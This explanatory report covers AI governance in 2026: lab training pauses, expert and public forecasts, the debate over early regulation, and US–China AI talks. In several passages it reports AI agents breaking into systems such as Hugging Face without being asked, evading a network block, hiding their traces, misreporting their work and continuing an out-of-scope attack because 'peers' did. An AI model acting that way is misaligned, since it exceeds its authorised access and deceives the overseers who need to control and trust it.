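Both companies also paused some of their own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused again in September and had resumed by mid-November, after cutting its models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI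 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Governments learned about these pauses from company announcements, much as the public did, and could not independently confirm that training had stopped.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Three days earlier, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline had got around a network block and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI published its account on 25 September. The Australian prime minister had announced the Medicare breach the day before. Unless Altman mentioned these events at the briefing, most of the diplomats heard his general warning before they could learn of two specific reasons for it.

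Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risks, has also briefed Congress. Private briefings can reach legislators who would never read a system card. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to one in September on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), an article in RedState, a conservative outlet sceptical of the warnings. But legislators at a briefing hear what the speaker has chosen to present, and without technical staff of their own they will struggle to judge whether a rival expert's account is any better.

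### What experts and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would have an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success.

| Group | Approximate size of panel | How the institute chose them | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 60 | Strong records in earlier geopolitical forecasting | 2028 |
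| Experts | More than 300 | Work in AI science, industry, economics or policy | 2030 |
| US public | 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the population | 2037 |

The median member of the public expected this ability seven years later than the median expert. This matters for legislation because a law taking effect in 2030 could reasonably seem early to someone who expects AI to handle a day's work unaided in 2037, but late to someone who expects it in 2028. The true difference between experts and the public may be larger, because people who volunteer for repeated forecasting studies probably follow the news more closely than average.

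The experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress. In spring 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the 80% horizon was a quarter of that, or about four hours, one more doubling would bring it to eight. At a doubling time of four to seven months, that would happen in the second half of 2026. Even if the 80% horizon was only an eighth of the 50% horizon, the trend would reach eight hours by mid-2027, before any of the three median forecasts.

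This calculation starts from a measurement at the limit of what METR can test, so it could be far off, and the forecasters may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. Still, judging by recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Industry leaders have publicly predicted faster progress than either the experts or the public in the survey. They may be right because they have seen unreleased models, but they also have products to sell, which may lead them to overestimate progress.

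The experts sound less alarmed on longer-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A government could face serious cyberattacks by AI agents decades before a model met that standard, so the late date is no reason to delay preparing for such attacks.

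Small differences in wording can also change what these answers mean. The institute corrected an early report on the panel after a critic noticed a problem with one question, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, which differs slightly from asking what they thought would happen.

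### Worry without knowledge

Pew Research Center has polled people on how they feel about AI, which is different from what they know about it. In June 2025 it asked about 5,000 US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half chose "more concerned" and only 10% "more excited", according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). An earlier Pew report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 51% of the public but only 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited.

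The public is more worried about AI than experts are, even though it expects AI to improve more slowly. A person can worry about losing a job, or about faked videos of a relative, without believing that a model will soon do a full day's work unaided. Pew's question mentions daily life, so people may think of these worries before they think of a laboratory losing control of an AI agent. The answers are good evidence that voters would welcome action on AI, but they don't reliably show which dangers voters have in mind.

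Pew's survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), found that in the median country only about a third of adults had heard or read a lot about AI. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States, where 47% had little or none. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) nonetheless found that four-fifths of Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, while about a tenth preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible.

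These polls all predate the incidents of 2026. The exit poll after the US midterm elections in November suggests that the subject has since become more important to voters. But its question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared a rogue AI agent.

Evidence on legislators is thinner and older. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI, but many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Local officials do not regulate frontier models, and the surveys predate the sale of capable agents, so national legislators might answer differently today.

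More recently, the campaign group ControlAI reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that most of the British parliamentarians it met knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot. ControlAI wants strict regulation and did not survey a random sample, but its account is believable because few legislators have a reason to watch an agent work for hours. Asking a chatbot to improve a speech shows a legislator very little of what a company sees when it runs a thousand agents overnight.

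### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Sceptics point out that a company can profit from describing its product as dangerously powerful. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from listing its shares. Investors might well read a warning that AI will soon automate research as a promise of enormous revenue. Rules can also help large companies, because OpenAI can easily afford a compliance department that might ruin a start-up. Critics have made this charge against both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has cautioned against fear-driven messages, but he has an interest too, since a slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

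The industry letter is vulnerable to this objection. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language and that he had already discussed pacing AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. The letter called for government action without committing any signatory to slow down, so the two companies gave up little by endorsing it. If a company would have issued the same warning whether or not it believed the danger was real, the warning alone is not evidence of the danger.

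Shelving GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI more, so it is better evidence that the company's worry was genuine. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts public safety before profit, because a company acting purely out of self-interest might have cancelled the release too. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work, and another break-in just before a funding round could have been very expensive.

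In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except their companies, The Hill reported. Six signed anonymously. They had far less authority than the chief scientists who signed the 2026 letter, but their warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because they were criticising the companies and had less to gain.

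Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". RedState objects that he was working with a communications firm tied to the AI safety movement, although he had told Fox News that no third party was involved in his publicity. If RedState is right, that is a good reason to distrust his account of his own campaign, but it does not affect whether the models are dangerous, as RedState more or less concedes. His four months at the company are a better reason for caution about his warning, since he may not have seen much of its work.

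Independent evidence is the best answer to the charge of self-interest, and it already exists for some risks. People don't have to trust Altman or Amodei, for example, to believe that agents sometimes break into systems without being asked. Hugging Face found the attack in its own records before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and AISI's tests of Astra undercut OpenAI's claim that the model was better at staying within its instructions.

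The claim that AI will soon build better AI is much harder to check from outside the companies. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks such as finding the cause of failed experiments, and rated it "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. It was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating. Zvi thinks these tests are adequate only when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. Governments don't have that experience, so they still depend heavily on what the companies tell them about the risk that the industry letter treats as most urgent.

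## Is it a mistake for governments to move slowly?

It is a mistake for governments to be slow to gather evidence, hire technical staff and repair weak computer systems, because even leading critics of strict AI laws want these things done. It is much harder to say whether governments should also move quickly to restrict what companies build or release. One camp wants binding rules before a disaster. Another fears that early rules will slow the country that adopts them and help its rivals. A third thinks AI spreads slowly enough for ordinary policymaking to cope, as long as governments do that work.

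| Disputed point | Act early | Hold back | Build resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does a new ability cause harm? | Possibly within months | Critics exaggerate the danger | Over decades for jobs, much sooner for cyberattacks |
| Can society undo the harm? | Not always | Officials can step in case by case | Usually, if its defences are good |
| Does a slower state lose a race? | Possibly, so states should slow down together | Yes, to China | Rivals catch up within months anyway |

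### Acting on weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues wrote their 2026 report to help governments with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence, which may come from a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, says that early measures may prove unnecessary.

Evidence on AI also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 report, published in February, described agents that could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In April, Britain's AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge", as quoted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

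People who favour early action say that acting too late is a worse mistake than acting too early. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although this may take years, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or bring back the victims of an engineered disease.

They also point out that governments need years to build expertise. AISI took two years to build a technical staff of about 100 and test 30 models. A government that started hiring after a disaster would have to manage the emergency without such a team.

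Legislators also tend to write poor rules in a crisis. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any information on bomb-making over the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped a criminal. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tell this story in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) as a warning against drastic restrictions, but it is an equally good argument for writing rules before a crisis.

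Governments can ease the dilemma by starting with laws that produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends public transparency, access for outside researchers, and reporting of harmful events. These measures are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because they help governments find that out.

Governments could also pass a strict rule now that takes effect only if a model shows a particular ability. For example, a law could require a developer to restrict any model that can take over a simulated hospital network. The restriction would burden developers little if no model ever managed it. But the rule relies on tests that models cannot recognise or cheat on, and Bengio and colleagues found that these are becoming harder to design.

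### The Trump administration's case for restraint

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance that the United States had to win. In December, Trump's order against state AI laws gave another reason to limit regulation, that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

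On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He said only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. In another post that day, he attributed the concern about AI to America's large lead and warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*).

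There is a serious argument for relying on presidential action instead of a new law. A US law binds American companies but not Chinese ones, whereas a president can deal with one dangerous model without slowing down every developer. Trump said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk, and one of its more advanced models had been temporarily banned.

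The weakness of this approach is that a president can only stop a danger he knows about. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and no official noticed in time to intervene. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former White House chief of staff, compared the situation to driving on a dark, winding road "with the headlights off".

The administration has accepted some guardrails. Its 2025 plan already called for testing frontier models for national security risks. Trump issued a fuller order of his own in June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking the earlier one, and it set up the voluntary scheme for testing models before release. He signed the White House Accord 15 days after dismissing guardrails, although Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry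 accord*.

At their meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models do not enter other systems "in unexpected ways", Reuters reported. They have until 31 December to announce it.

Trump's officials are still reluctant to make such promises compulsory. In a memorandum of 13 October, the Justice Department told its AI task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord legally binding, and the Super Intelligence Force must consider mandatory reporting of breaches.

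Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, takes a middle position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks companies can regulate themselves effectively but need the government's help to ensure safety and win public trust.

Early rules can have the wrong target. If the EU had quickly enacted the European Commission's 2021 draft, it would have had no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. The worry about small firms is reasonable for laws on everyday uses of AI, which can apply to a ten-person company selling recruitment software. It is less convincing for California's and New York's frontier laws, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford to write a safety plan.

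### The scholarly case against drastic restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more careful argument for restraint. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it

- restricts an activity because of harms that officials expect but have not seen,
- limits the freedom of people who did not cause the harm, and
- relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of normal lawmaking.

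The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Requiring a licence for every new model would need a very strong justification. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild. They fear that governments trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to demand more and more power, first over open-weight models and eventually over research.

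This argument also counts against Trump's way of handling AI. A president who acts alone against one company uses extraordinary power, even if he opposes regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the administration's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a concerning example of government control.

They do not oppose all AI laws. As a legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review, they object to overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

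### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it and its effects will depend on how institutions use it. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also describe electricity and the internet as normal.

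"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then change how they work. A method can improve suddenly, but the later stages take much longer. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

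Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Failures like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious, which gives governments time to prepare.

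Institutions can also adapt after a shock. Automated trading probably contributed to the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden collapse in US share prices. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judged readiness for catastrophic risks similarly: "We have work to do but we're on track."

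In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether AI is normal at all. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agreed with them that its effect on jobs had been slow, but argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. He thought this could justify preventing companies from selling some products.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption. They accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and governments can influence that by investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

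To guard against cyberattacks, governments could pay experts to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and use AI to help fix them. To guard against biological weapons, they could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures help whether the danger comes from an American model, a Chinese model or something other than AI, but a ban on releasing a model stops working once someone else builds a similar one.

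Resilience needs a competent government, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has a poor record here. It would have to pass budgets, coordinate agencies and advise thousands of local bodies, which is harder than giving orders to six companies. They warn that policymakers who don't invest now may have to take extraordinary measures later. Their argument therefore supports moving quickly on defences, although a minister could easily misread it as a reason to wait.

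### How the events of 2026 changed their view

The original essay assumed that most risks would come from using AI, not from developing it. The attack on Hugging Face did not fit that assumption, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still thought known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. In their view, the rogue agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, as one would expect if the danger grows gradually.

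They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, and call these a key way to "pace the frontier". These positions put them much closer to those who want early rules than their 2025 essay did.

The economist Daron Acemoglu also doubts that the incidents show AI becoming too advanced to control. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he blames companies for training models to score well on narrow measures, such as the share of tasks completed, which can teach them to cheat. One agent noted in its reasoning that an attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Acemoglu wants companies to build models for narrower purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor put more emphasis on restricting what an agent can reach, because better training alone will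 not prevent every failure. A government could reasonably ask companies for both narrower models and restrictions on what agents can reach.

### Encryption and internet security

The US government tried to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can use it, before most people had used the technology. Officials restricted its export, proposed a way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

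The controls did lasting damage. To comply with them, companies built deliberately weak encryption into exported software. In 2015, about 15 years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

The comparison with AI holds best for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, just as anyone could copy encryption software. It is weaker for training a frontier model, which requires large numbers of scarce chips that a government can monitor. The encryption rules also made a protective product worse, which a duty to report incidents doesn't do to an AI model. So the case is a good warning against bans and compulsory design changes, but a poor one against transparency laws.

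Internet security is an example of late regulation. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers and spread much further than he intended. The US government funded an emergency response centre within weeks, but Congress did not pass a general law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents until 2022. By then, worms had caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers had knocked major shopping sites offline.

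Companies eventually improved their defences by paying people who found bugs, testing software automatically and releasing fixes faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a success for resilience, but concede that earlier government action might have reduced the harm.

They also consider the Morris worm a good analogy for what AI may be about to do. As in the Hugging Face attack, an experiment got out of control. But few essential services depended on the internet in 1988, so society could learn from failures that did relatively little damage. Today a similar failure could disrupt hospitals. Prosecutors also convicted the worm's author under a hacking law passed two years earlier, but it is unclear whom they could convict if nobody at a company intended its agent to break in.

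### How fast does capability become harm?

At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and Bengio and colleagues found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of users is a poor guide to how much people use AI. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If that share stays low, governments have more time to prepare for job losses.

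The Hugging Face attack shows that adoption matters much less for cyber risk. Biological attacks probably fall in between, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot cannot supply.

Better records of cyberattacks could settle much of the dispute over cyber risk. Because open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, criminals may soon have a model that can take over a small network. If successful attacks on schools and hospitals rise sharply in 2027, the case for early restrictions will strengthen. If they don't, this will support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most cybercriminals find it harder to make money from a break-in than to carry one out. To assess biological risk, researchers could run trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with or without a current model.

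### Can society undo the damage?

Suppose a safety rule costs £100 million a year and would prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the disaster would cause £5 billion of repairable damage, the rule prevents an average of £50 million of damage a year, and the government might do better to wait for more evidence. If the disaster would cause £100 billion of permanent damage, the rule prevents an average of £1 billion of damage a year, ten times its cost.

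But the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the £100 billion disaster is 0.01% a year, the rule is worth only £10 million. In a 2024 essay listed in their *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of AI's existential risk "too unreliable to inform policy". Those who favour early action can answer that a government with no reliable estimate has no better grounds for assuming a low probability than a high one.

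The known incidents of 2026 mostly caused repairable damage. Services Australia closed its website, and Hugging Face kept operating. Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured by how badly the agents hid their traces, but the public knows only about the agents that somebody caught, and others may have hidden their traces better.

Independent searches of several companies' records would be a fair test of the view that danger grows gradually. If they found only more small break-ins, that view would become more credible. A serious incident with no smaller ones before it would count heavily against it, but governments should not wait for that kind of proof.

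### Does a slower state lose a race?

The race argument holds only if safety rules slow developers down significantly, a rival doesn't slow down too, and a small lead brings a lasting advantage. The evidence for each of these is mixed.

China has required security assessments before AI models launch publicly since 2023, and its developers' models still trail the leading American ones by only months. This suggests a state can regulate AI without falling far behind. However, many of the officials' questions concerned political speech, so China's experience is weak evidence of how much a strict licensing system would set developers back.

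OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can afford a short delay. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, shelved GPT-6.1 and released a successor 50 days after the news broke, while raising money at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Investors are more worried about a general slowdown, and share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. A delay of years could have very different effects from a delay of weeks.

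Whether a rival would also slow down depends on diplomacy and on whether each side can check what the other is doing. If they can't, a government that restrains its own companies has to trust that its rival is doing the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a lead would last, because the core techniques are well known and a capable state can catch up within months. This weakens the race argument, but it also means restricting American models would delay a danger by only a few months. Defenders could use those months to find and repair weaknesses, but only if they were ready to start.

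A lead of a few months could matter far more if AI systems began to build much better successors on their own. The leading country might then widen its lead, and its government would have much less time to notice a loss of control. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is a break of this kind, though he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

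The public evidence does not yet show such a break. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. However, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. Repeating such trials on the newest internal models, with outside researchers judging the results, would show whether the evidence for a break is getting stronger. A government could arrange this only if it had access to the models and employed staff who understood them.

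## What have the US and Chinese presidents said and agreed about AI risk?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that their governments will hold talks on AI risks and set up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Both governments have published both commitments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the presidents also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but that agreement did not appear in any written statement released after their meeting. Neither president has publicly committed his country to slow its developers down, limit what they build, or let the other country inspect their work.

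| Meeting in 2026 | American text | Chinese text | What both texts contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Does not mention AI | The presidents agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI | Nothing on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue and an incident channel on "SI" | A dialogue and an incident channel on "AI" | The dialogue and the channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No written statement of the military agreement | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Nothing on military AI |

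### San Francisco, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, before Trump's second term. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the current dialogue to that summit. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the talks with Seth Center of the US State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). China also sent officials from its science ministry, its industry ministry and its internet regulator.

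Each side explained how it saw AI risks and what it was doing about them. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement or joint project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two delegations came for different reasons. China put diplomats who dealt with the whole US-China relationship in charge, and seemed to value the talks mainly as a way to steady that relationship. The United States sent national security officials, who were more interested in the dangers of the technology.

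After Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Neither president was likely to want a machine to make that decision, so the statement required little compromise. It also left both armed forces free to use AI in the steps before the decision, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile. But it gave the two governments specific wording to build on, and Chinese scholars still treat it as an existing consensus.

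The Geneva talks did not continue. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments agreed on a second round in discussions with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, but they had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, Trump's officials then showed little interest in reviving the talks and concentrated on chip exports when they negotiated with China about AI. The change of president is probably the main reason the talks lapsed, since Biden's appointees had run the American side and their successors had no obligation to continue. It does not explain why eight months passed after Geneva without a second meeting. China's anger over chip restrictions may have contributed to that delay.

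### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results, including 200 Boeing aircraft, renewed access for American beef and a shared view that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. He was answering a question at a press briefing and gave no agenda or date for the dialogue.

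This agreement appears only in the Chinese text, but American officials supported it in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI guardrails. He wanted "some guardrails" but said it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

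Treasury Secretary Bessent also described the planned talks as one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The White House fact sheet left them out, even though the presidents had discussed AI. Its title promises benefits for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", so the White House may have thought that an agreement to talk did not belong in a list that included aircraft orders.

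Bessent said Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had taken over a simulated company network in British tests a month earlier, was a sudden jump in ability. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank in Beijing, also cited Mythos in an essay published on the first day of the visit. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules.

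However, the two countries may have wanted to discuss different risks. Bessent mainly wanted to keep models from dangerous groups. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wanted the talks to cover cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or civilian AI, and said China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

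Her warning points to a real difficulty with Bessent's protocol. Two of the strongest open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese developers. Keeping powerful models away from criminals would require restricting such releases, which would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones that already keep their best models closed. Beijing could easily see a sincere safety proposal as an attempt to weaken its industry.

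### The officials' talks in September

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. They met on the weekend of 19–20 September, during the eighth round of a wider trade negotiation. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

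He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks with Bessent, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They discussed AI's possible risks and public benefits, and agreed to create a dedicated line for major AI emergencies. Public accounts give few other details. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in the wider trade consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The two governments described the Geneva talks in almost the same way.

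The Chinese vice premier and US treasury secretary now in charge far outrank the officials who chaired the 2024 Geneva meeting, so they can more easily get a decision from their presidents. Their trade teams also meet often, whereas the Geneva delegations never met again. But neither man is a specialist in AI, and the American testers at CAISI work for the Commerce Department, not the Treasury. Because the same team negotiates tariffs, the AI talks could also suffer when the tariff talks go badly. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

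### The two Washington texts

The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's three-day state visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua published China's version the next day, as the seventh item in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | White House | China |
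|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The sides "agree on the establishment" of a China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
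| Name of the technology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the name, the clauses match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. This makes the dialogue and the channel the best documented commitments on AI that the two presidents have made. The commitments are modest because neither clause defines an incident or mentions testing models, nuclear weapons or any limit on what a country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of event would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

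Two other items matter for AI, though neither text connects them to it. The Chinese list says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI system on a warship misread an approaching aircraft, officers might well use a military line before a civilian one. The American fact sheet, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says Trump "advocated" arms control negotiations with Russia and China. That wording doesn't show how Xi responded, and the Chinese list omits the subject.

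Trump's own remarks were less consistent than the texts. Before the summit, he posted that he expected to discuss SI at length but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Welcoming Xi to the White House on 24 September, he listed SI among the "pressing issues" and said that decisions on them could promote peace for decades (The Sentinel's *Trump Welcomes Xi to White House, Hails ‘Great Friendship’ and Trade Progress*). Afterwards he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed SI at length, but also that they had not spent much time on it (Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*).

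Xi was more consistent. He said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to the Chinese foreign ministry, he also wanted the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and to work together against misuse (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). His appeal to stop guarding against each other probably refers to American export controls, so his case for cooperation on safety included a request that Washington was unlikely to grant.

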